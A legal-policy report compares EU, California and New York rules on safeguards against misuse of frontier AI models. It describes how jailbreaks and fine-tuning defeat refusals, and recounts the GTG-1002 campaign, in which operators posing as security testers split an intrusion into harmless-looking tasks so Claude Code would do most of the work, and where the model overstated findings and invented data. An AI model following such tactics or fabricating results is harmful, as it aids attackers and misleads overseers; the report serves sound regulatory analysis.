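# Legal requirements for safeguards against AI misuse in the EU, California and New York

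## What misuse safeguards are and how a law can require them

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause rare, large-scale harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text and code. The most capable can give real help to specialists in biology and computer security, and they could give attackers the same help. Developers therefore use safeguards, and until 2025 they did so largely at their own discretion. The European Union, California and New York have since introduced rules concerning these safeguards.

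Whether such rules can work depends partly on how the legislature words the duty and partly on engineering, because nobody can enforce a standard that no safeguard meets.

### The main safeguards and how they fail

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, catalogued the measures in use in June 2025, together with their known weaknesses.

Before training starts, a developer can use data filtering to remove material such as documents about weapons development from the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. But the research that would help someone modify a dangerous virus also helps people develop vaccines, so a developer that removed all of it would end up with a poor model for medicine. A model may also piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material. And a user can put the missing knowledge back, either in the conversation or by fine-tuning,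 which means training the model further on new examples.

Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline certain requests by showing it examples of good refusals or rewarding it for refusing. According to the Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying abilities in place. This leaves the model open to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to give help its safeguards should block. A small amount of fine-tuning can also undo the refusals. Developers patch jailbreaks as they find them, but a model with too much refusal training starts turning away people with ordinary medical questions.

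Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read what the user types and what the main model writes, and block either one if it looks dangerous. Anthropic built such filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, and the Forum reports that they held off "universal" jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) through thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. That is good evidence for one design at one time, though the Forum is the developers' own trade body. Filters also slow the service down and use computing power. Stricter settings stop more attacks but also block more legitimate users, and no setting catches a harmful purpose that does not show in the text.

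Account monitoring works over a longer period. The developer keeps logs, looks for patterns that no single message would reveal, sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, and closes accounts or, in severe cases, goes to the police. Human review is slow, and keeping logs intrudes on privacy. A banned user can also return under a false name, so the effectiveness of a ban depends on how well the developer checks identity.

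Vetted access and staged access limit who can use a model. Under vetted access, the developer opens a version of the model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The Forum gives the example of a model that discusses pathogens more freely with verified medical researchers. Under staged access, the developer releases the model to a small group first and expands access as it sees that its controls work. Both fail when someone passes the vetting with false credentials or when a malicious user gains control of an honest user's account.

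Filters, account monitoring and access controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can't apply these safeguards to downloaded copies. People who download the model can add their own filters, but they don't have to. The only remaining safeguards are the effects of data filtering and refusal training on the parameters, and fine-tuning can erode both. A legal duty to keep a particular safeguard running would therefore be routine for a company that hosts its model but close to impossible for one that releases the parameters.

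Since every safeguard lets some misuse through, developers combine several and test them both individually and together. It is less clear how much those tests prove. The Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable methods for judging how well behavioural training works, which is a problem for anyone who wants the law to require that such training be effective.

### Five ways to write the rule

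Lawmakers have faced versions of this problem when regulating kitchens, staircases and aircraft. Their solutions fall into five broad kinds, which differ in practice mostly in what an inspector has to check.

A prescriptive rule names the safeguard. The International Building Code, a model text that American states and cities adopt as law, limits stair risers to seven inches in most buildings other than private homes, and an inspector can check this with a tape measure. An equivalent AI law would require every model above a certain size to have an output filter, and the inspector would look for the filter. Such rules are easy to check, but the drafter has to know in advance which measure works and whether every developer can carry it out. California faced this problem with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that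 the bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Developers cannot do this for copies that run on other people's machines, and the same paper reports that critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

A process rule requires steps, such as assessing, deciding and documenting, and leaves the choice of safeguard to the company. European food hygiene law works this way. A food business must analyse its hazards, find the points in production where it can control them, set limits, monitor them and keep records. A dairy and a sandwich factory will choose quite different controls, and both can comply. An inspector reads the plan and the logs to check whether staff followed the plan. At an AI developer, an inspector would want the risk assessment, the record of the decision to release, and proof that the assessment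 came first. However, a company can follow each step carefully and still choose a safeguard that fails.

Under a self-binding rule, a company writes its own commitments and the law requires it to keep them. American airlines, for example, must keep a maintenance manual and maintain their aircraft in line with it, so an inspector can compare a mechanic's work with the manual. New York's AI law takes the same approach. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Such a rule is easier to enforce when the company has made a specific commitment, such as a named filter on a named class of requests, than when it has promised only "appropriate measures". Aviation regulators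 partly address this problem by reviewing an airline's maintenance programme before the airline flies. Without such a review, a company decides for itself how strict its commitments are.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report information. For example, American packaged food must carry a nutrition panel, but that rule does not limit how much sugar the food contains. An inspector can easily see whether the panel is there, and a laboratory can test whether its figures are true. With a misuse safeguard, it is just as easy to check that a report appeared on time and is complete, but much harder to check that it is true, because the evidence is in the developer's internal test results. Disclosure can still change conduct, since customers, journalists and rival companies read what a developer publishes.

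An outcome rule sets a required result but not how to achieve it. Henry Papadatos's *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can observe that rate before approving a new aircraft. Manufacturers instead show compliance through engineering analysis, much of it based on the known failure rates of parts. Papadatos wants regulators to work towards explicit thresholds of acceptable risk for AI too, but acknowledges that they are hard to define for all risks at present.

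The analogy is weakest for misuse because, unlike a worn bearing, a person attempting a jailbreak deliberately looks for weak points. A filter that stopped every test attack in March may fail in April because somebody has found a new way around it. An inspector enforcing an outcome rule would have to attack the safeguard, or hire people who can, and then argue about how much a single successful attack proves.

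Statutes often mix these kinds. One example from outside weapons and cyberattacks is a new EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026. Where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible output, a provider breaks the ban unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them. That is close to an outcome rule, but the recitals, the legislation's explanatory preamble, also give examples of adequate measures, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filtering and abuse detection. The Irish law firm William Fry infers from this list, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), that a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show adequacy. The listed measures are not compulsory, though, and a provider that reliably prevented such images by other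 means would comply.

### The instruments and their dates

Four texts govern misuse safeguards at the most capable models, two of them European and two American.

- July 2025: the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the date of publication on European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page is 10 July. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models.
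- August 2025: the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- September 2025: California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.
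- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that month and, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU has postponed only part of its AI Act. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025 as planned, and the power to fine followed in August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

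The US federal government has tried to displace state AI laws but has not yet passed a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. Meanwhile, New York is considering a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would add annual outside safety audits and fines for each day of a violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

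### What the Code is worth in law

Developers must comply with the AI Act, but signing the Code is voluntary. The Code sets out one way to meet the Act's duties, and the European Commission states on a question-and-answer page last updated in July 2026 that the Code "does not impose obligations". A developer that signs the Code, called a signatory, agrees to follow its measures and relies on them to show that it complies with the Act.

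According to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory that follows every measure could still be in breach. The Code also creates no duties of its own, so a signatory that skips a measure does not break the law merely by doing so, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies.

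In the extract that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Act's recitals let developers "rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The recitals give a stronger effect to European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that Europe's standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Following one of these creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator starts from the assumption that the company complies. Commentators sometimes attribute this stronger effect to the Code as well, as Papadatos did in AI Frontiers.

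In an opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code meets the requirements of the relevant articles of the Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, the Commission may give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, which is binding. In July 2026, the Commission still described the Code as voluntary on its own page.

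The European Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign the Code keep to it. Developers that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, will know less about what they do.

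Most of the best-known developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers misuse safeguards, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Signatories may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide again whether to sign any revised text.

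## Which developers, models and harmful uses the laws cover

Under the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's duties depend first on how much computing went into training its model. This is measured in operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. More operations usually mean a more capable model. Developers also know before training starts roughly how many operations they will use, so they can tell whether they will have to comply.

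### Developers and models

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as drawing up technical documentation and adopting a copyright policy. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risk, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law currently presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

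A developer can contest the presumption, but must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions reach, scalability and scaffolding (the software built around a model) as reasons why a less advanced model might still pose systemic risk.

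Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers was not reported.

California set its threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose group also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

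SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it deals with safeguards through that framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the act does not require them to have misuse safeguards. The act's civil penalty section also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that doesn't publish its report faces no fine under it.

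A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model probably has no duties under SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use", and fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the threshold. If that reading is right, the law does not apply to a firm that removes the refusals from a downloaded open-weight model.

The revenue test drew the sharpest criticism. Late amendments had raised it from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should be based on a model's risk, regardless of the developer's size. Their letter, printed in the California Legislature's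 *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. It also quoted the governor's expert working group, which had cautioned against such thresholds. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

The objection is sound in principle, since a dangerous answer does the same harm whoever trained the model. But the gap is probably narrow, because few companies can pay for a training run of this size without large sales. It would still include a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold very little.

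California cannot change either threshold without new legislation. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation. Under the final act, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who falls under the definitions, which is difficult at present because usually only the developer knows how many operations it used. The European Commission can amend the EU figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

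The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, adopts California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which on its face includes a model that runs in California and has users in New York. The bill exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only for their academic research on AI, so the exemption would not cover a university's sale of access to a frontier model. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research computing project, and a related institute.

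New York makes it easier than California to see which developers accept that the law applies to them. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. A journalist or rival company could notice if a developer was missing from the list. California's SB 53 does not create a list of this kind.

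### What counts as a serious enough harm

A developer above these thresholds has to guard only against the harms that the law covers. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, with no minimum number of victims. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

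The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes the Act's general definition more concrete by listing four "specified" risks, in Appendix 1.4 of the chapter whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led. Signatories must assess all four and look for others, and the Code gives examples ranging from major accidents to child sexual abuse material. A developer that has not signed works from the Act's general definition, so it has more room to argue that a given misuse is not covered.

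SB 53 instead defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. New York's definition is the same. According to California Assembly staff, an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths, so the legislature widened the bill on this point while narrowing most of the rest.

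| | The Code's four specified risks | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them | Attacks by the model with no meaningful human oversight |
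| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | No equivalent |
| Other crimes | No specified risk, though a signatory's own search may identify one | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model with no meaningful human oversight |
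| Minimum scale | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Publicly available information | No express exclusion | Excluded if accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form |

Two limits in the state definitions matter a great deal for misuse.

California and New York count a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which excludes most of what people usually mean by hacking with AI. Neither state defines "meaningful" or "cyberattack". The weapons clause has no such condition, so the definition covers a model that helps a person make a nerve agent but not one that helps a person shut down a hospital's computers. A year earlier, California's legislature had considered a broader bill, SB 1047, which also counted damage from a model that gave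 precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

California's limit could arguably be read narrowly. One of SB 53's findings, the statements of purpose at its start, lists "malicious uses" and AI-enabled hacking among the sources of catastrophic risk, and a closing provision requires the act to be construed liberally to serve its purposes. A court might therefore decide that a person who glances at a summary and clicks "approve" is not exercising meaningful oversight. A court would have more difficulty ignoring the oversight condition altogether, since it is in the definition itself.

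New York's act repeats the limit word for word. The argument for a wider reading is weaker there because the matching finding omits the reference to malicious uses and hacking, and the bill has no clause on liberal construction. However, New York's new office may make rules to implement the act, and it could use them to clarify "meaningful" before any case reaches a court. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

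The California and New York laws exclude the risk from information a model outputs if it is already publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. California added this limit in the September 2025 amendments, which the Assembly committee described as a response to opponents' concerns, and New York repeats it word for word. Because the source cannot be another foundation model, a developer cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model would have given it as well.

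### A novice seeking help with a pathogen

The safeguard duties in all these texts concern the risk that a model poses, so they apply before anyone makes a harmful request. The question is whether a developer has to plan for a request such as someone with no laboratory training asking how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen.

Signatories to the EU's Code must assess the risk that a model helps novices cause harm. The Code's first specified risk covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors at every stage from design to use, and novices are the clearest example of people those barriers now keep out. Signatories do not have to predict a number of deaths. They could still dispute the word "significantly", for instance by showing that novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. That argument bears on how serious the risk is and which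 safeguards are appropriate, but signatories would still have to assess the risk.

The California and New York laws probably cover a large frontier developer whose model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, if the case meets three conditions. The help must be "expert-level", which describes the assistance and not the person who receives it, so the user's inexperience is no defence. The result must be a biological weapon, which neither act defines. The foreseeable harm must reach more than 50 people or $1 billion in property damage. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could plausibly harm more than 50 people, but a toxin used to poison one household would not.

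The developer's best defence is the exclusion for public information. Much of microbiology is in textbooks and journals, and a developer could argue that its model only repeats them. But the exclusion applies only if the information is public in a similar form. A model that collects steps from dozens of papers, adapts them to the user's equipment and explains why the last attempt failed has produced something that no published source contains, even if every fact in it is public. No court has decided whether such tailored advice is "substantially similar" to scattered sources, or whether an article behind a paywall is "publicly accessible". The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not obviously protect a developer whose model ordered materials or operated laboratory equipment for the user.

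### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The cyber limit can be tested against a real case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The operators claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

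Anthropic, which develops Claude, estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one example sequence, Anthropic estimates that Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

SB 53 was not yet in force during the campaign, and its plain wording suggests it would not require safeguards against the same campaign today, because people supervised the attack. Anthropic describes them as having "strategic supervisory roles", and they approved the steps that turned scanning into a break-in. They also had a practical reason to check the work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Someone could argue the opposite, since Anthropic also calls the attack "largely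 executed without human intervention at scale" and the law is unclear about which "conduct" a court should examine. People supervised the campaign as a whole, but perhaps nobody supervised the hours of work between two approvals. No court has ruled on this, but the first reading seems stronger.

The harm may also be too small to qualify. Anthropic reports no deaths and does not estimate the value of the stolen data. Both state laws count intangible property, so losses from stolen trade secrets could in principle exceed $1 billion. But the damage must come from a single incident, and it is unclear whether intrusions at several companies count as one.

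The limit may matter less than this suggests, because a model that can do 80 or 90 percent of such a campaign under supervision may soon be able to do all of it unsupervised. Its developer would then have to address the risk of unsupervised attacks, and a filter that blocks those would probably hinder supervised ones too. Until then, neither state's definition clearly covers attacks in which a person approves the model's actions.

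The Code has no such gap, because it applies regardless of who was in charge of the attack. Its cyber offence risk includes significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations through "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling", which fairly describes what GTG-1002 did. A signatory might dispute whether 30 targets make an attack "large-scale", or whether a well-resourced state group shows anything about lower barriers for others, but it would still have to assess the risk. The EU duties had applied for about six weeks when Anthropic discovered the campaign, though older models were still in their transition period.

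### A mass persuasion campaign

Suppose a political group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters, tailoring each one to the voter's fears, without telling them that a machine is writing.

The Code's fourth specified risk, harmful manipulation, fits this case closely. It covers the targeting of large populations "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", particularly in long exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. A signatory must therefore assess the risk and, if it is unacceptable, mitigate it. The word "distortion" is difficult to apply because campaigns have always tried to change minds, and Appendix 1.4 does not distinguish a persuasive argument from a distorting one. A chatbot that openly identified itself and made accurate arguments would be a much harder case. A developer that has not signed would have to ask whether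 the campaign has foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole, and the Commission's question-and-answer document lists disinformation at scale as an example of systemic risk. No EU court has ruled on either text.

Neither California nor New York requires safeguards against using a model to influence an election, because this does not count as a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, however many people the campaign reaches and whether or not a human directs it. Fraud is the closest harm that the state definitions cover. If a model ran a mass scam on its own, that could be "theft by false pretense", and the laws would cover the risk if losses from a single incident could exceed $1 billion. A false rumour that cut a company's market value by the same amount would not count, because both acts exclude the loss of value of equity.

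Developers may still promise safeguards against persuasion or human-directed hacking in the frameworks they publish. It is unclear whether a state could enforce such a promise, because both acts define a framework as protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks. A developer that broke the promise could argue that it was never legally part of the framework, even though it appeared in the same document.

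## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require of safeguards

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives developers of models classified as posing systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weak points. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

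Misuse safeguards fall under the Act's duty to mitigate risks, but Article 55(1) does not specify how good they have to be. It does not mention filters or refusal training, set a tolerable number of jailbreaks, or define how far a developer must reduce a risk to have "mitigated" it.

The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues separates safety mitigations, which include misuse safeguards, from security mitigations, which protect the model's parameters from theft. It allows signatories to release a model only if they have judged the remaining risk acceptable.

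### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

A signatory to the Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. For example, a signatory whose new model is unusually good at biology would have to finish the assessment before releasing it.

Because biological weapons are a specified risk, the developer has to assess them even if it thinks the danger is small. It writes scenarios, such as one in which a person with no laboratory training uses the model to grow a dangerous virus. It then gathers evidence from research and past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests might include a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

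Measure 4.1 then requires the developer to judge the risk against criteria it has set in its framework. For each specified risk, these must include risk tiers based on what a model can do. For example, tier one might be a model that explains textbook biology, tier two a model that lets novices complete difficult laboratory tasks, and tier three a model that helps experts design new pathogens. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached, but it does not specify the thresholds. The framework must also outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the developer will build a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

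The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. This is the weakest part of the procedure, because the Code sets no standard of acceptable risk independent of the developer's own criteria. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, since one company's tier two may be equivalent to another's tier three. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats in their biological evaluations.

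A developer may also want a marginal-risk clause, which would let it accept a risk because rival models already pose it. The AI Office limited these clauses in July 2026, at a meeting of the taskforce where it and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that developers may use them only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

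Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. If the hypothetical model reaches tier two and the developer argues that an output filter makes the risk acceptable, the risk must stay acceptable even after someone gets around the filter. The developer could, for example, add account monitoring that would catch that person later. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

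Under Measure 4.2, the strictest rule in this sequence, a signatory may continue developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must first take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The rule covers development as well as release, so a developer that found an unacceptable risk during training would have to address it before continuing.

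But the developer decides this itself. It must send the AI Office its framework and a Model Report explaining its reasons, and the Code does not require it to wait for approval before release.

Signatories have to keep monitoring their models after release and reassess the risk if something seriously undermines the original justification, such as a near miss or a new ability. A safeguard that was good enough at release may therefore need replacing later. Digital Magazin reports that, at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said this monitoring can include an analysis of how people actually use a model, which can feed into the risk assessment.

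### What Measure 5.1 requires of a safeguard

Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, contains a single measure. It mainly requires signatories to implement mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The measure gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of adversarial pressure.

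The Code then lists eight kinds of safeguard. Four are familiar: filtering the training data, monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access in stages. The others are tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk, techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, infrastructure for AI agents such as a way to identify them, and a catch-all for emerging methods. These are only examples, so a signatory could comply without using any of them, and using several doesn't guarantee compliance.

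In 2026 Anthropic, a signatory, staged access to its Claude Mythos model by limiting it to selected and vetted partners. It gave the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, as a reason, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026). Vetted access can also create risk if the trusted users receive a less restricted version. GovAI found that biological evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so it is wide enough to cover those given to trusted users.

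How strict the measure is depends on four of its words, and the Code's glossary defines two of them.

In the Code, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, not just examples. An appropriate safeguard must therefore be robust, and a signatory can't defend one that fails under jailbreaking by arguing that it was suitable in other ways.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the developer uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory could therefore meet the definition of "appropriate" by following best practice, without reaching the state of the art.

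The Code's recitals narrow that option, because in them signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The word "often" allows exceptions, and a recital guides the interpretation of a rule but is not itself a rule. Even so, a signatory whose model had reached a dangerous tier would struggle to justify keeping an older filter when a much better one was available.

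Because the Code requires only "necessary" safeguards, a signatory does not have to add ones that the risk doesn't justify. The recitals also encourage precise methods, such as ones that reduce biological risk without making the model much worse at medicine.

The hardest word to interpret is "sufficiently", which the glossary doesn't define. Under Commitment 5, safeguards must ensure that risks are acceptable under Commitment 4, so a safeguard is robust enough if it keeps the risk acceptable under criteria that the signatory wrote. The Code sets no minimum number of attempts that a safeguard must withstand and no maximum success rate for attackers. It also doesn't describe the attackers. Each signatory works out who might misuse the model in its own scenarios, and its testers must be at least as good as those people at drawing out the model's abilities.

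Complete robustness is not currently achievable. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, estimated in a November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could break safeguards in roughly half of cases with ten attempts. If every further set of ten attempts had the same chance of success, an attacker who made fifty would succeed about 97 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent in this way, and the International AI Safety Report (2026) found that many safeguards were improving. But the calculation helps explain why account monitoring that cuts an attacker off after a few suspicious requests may do more for robustness than a slightly better filter.

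There does not seem to be an official explanation of "sufficiently robust". The European Commission has started to publish studies on how to read the Code, but the following two do not interpret Commitment 5. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

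The October study's method could be applied to Measure 5.1, though. It considers the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the words, then practice in other safety-critical industries. This would probably favour a strict reading, because the recitals call for an interpretation that focuses on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The study also considers proportionality, a principle of EU law that would help a developer if a safeguard were very costly and the risk small.

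### Why the Code lists security measures but not misuse safeguards

Commitment 6 and Appendix 4, which require developers to protect the model's parameters, are far more concrete. They also matter for misuse, because anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks.

Appendix 4 pairs each objective with named measures. A signatory keeps a secure register of the devices and locations that store the parameters, to account for every copy. It encrypts the parameters with at least 256-bit security to protect them in storage and in transit. It has to check at least every six months who has permission to access them, and run background checks on staff who could access them. A signatory can depart from a listed measure, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently, but it must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective.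 An inspector can ask to see the register or, if the signatory doesn't keep one, ask what replaced it.

Under the security rules, signatories set their own security goal, but it must cover protection against insiders and non-state outside groups. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Commitment 5 has no equivalent description of a person trying to jailbreak a model.

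The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the same experts published that March, already contained this contrast, but both standards changed before July. The table compares the draft's headline commitments with the final text. Separate documents set out those draft commitments in more detail.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for misuse safeguards | "Proportionate and state-of-the-art" | "Appropriate", including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure |
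| How far to reduce the risk | To acceptable levels, and further as appropriate | To acceptable levels |
| Standard for protecting parameters | At least SL3, a security level proposed by the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent | The signatory's own security goal, with a list of measures and a duty to replace any it omits |
| Role of the risk assessment | It informs the decision whether to proceed | The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

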